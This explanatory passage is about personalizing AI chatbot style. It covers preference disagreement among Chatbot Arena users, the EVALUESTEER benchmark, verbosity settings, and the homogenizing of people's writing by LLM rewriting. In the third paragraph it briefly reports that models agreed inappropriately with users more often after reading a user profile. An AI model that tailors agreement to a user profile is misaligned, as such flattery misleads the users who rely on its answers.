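
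### Can one default suit everyone?

The change from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 would please readers who want the answer first but annoy those who valued the details. Preference training can't resolve this disagreement, because it usually learns a single reward for everyone, and few people may have the average taste. Among 115 active Chatbot Arena users, personal rankings of the models had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking when both were calculated with the Bradley-Terry model. For 57% of users, the correlation was near zero or negative. Elo ratings, a different way of scoring the same votes, gave a correlation of 0.43. The large gap between the two results suggests that part of the disagreement is noise from having few votes per person, but even a correlation of 0.43 is low enough that users' tastes may really differ.

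Reward models could in principle adapt to each user. EVALUESTEER, a 2025 benchmark, tests this with about 166,000 synthetic pairs of answers that differ in values and in four aspects of style: length, readability, confidence and warmth. A reward model or LLM judge reads a description of a user and must pick the answer that user would prefer. The best models were right less than 75% of the time with the full description, but more than 99% of the time when it contained only the preferences relevant to the pair. This suggests that they had trouble finding the relevant preferences among the others, not applying them.

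That is a reason to offer short, explicit settings like verbosity. With a setting, the model doesn't have to infer what the user wants, and it avoids the rise in inappropriate agreement that Bhattacharjee's team saw when models read a profile of the user. However, users have to find the setting, and three levels of length can only roughly describe anyone's taste.

When a product writes on a user's behalf, the text should sound like the user. 爱范儿 reports that Google updated Gmail in May 2026 so that Gemini can learn a user's tone and word choice from past emails. The same article describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* of more than 880,000 texts, in which language models polished or rewrote people's writing. The models usually kept the main content, but the texts became more alike, and the variance in their complexity fell by 21% to 50%. Even if each reader finds a default style acceptable,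 it can still be a loss when many people's writing takes on that style instead of their own styles.
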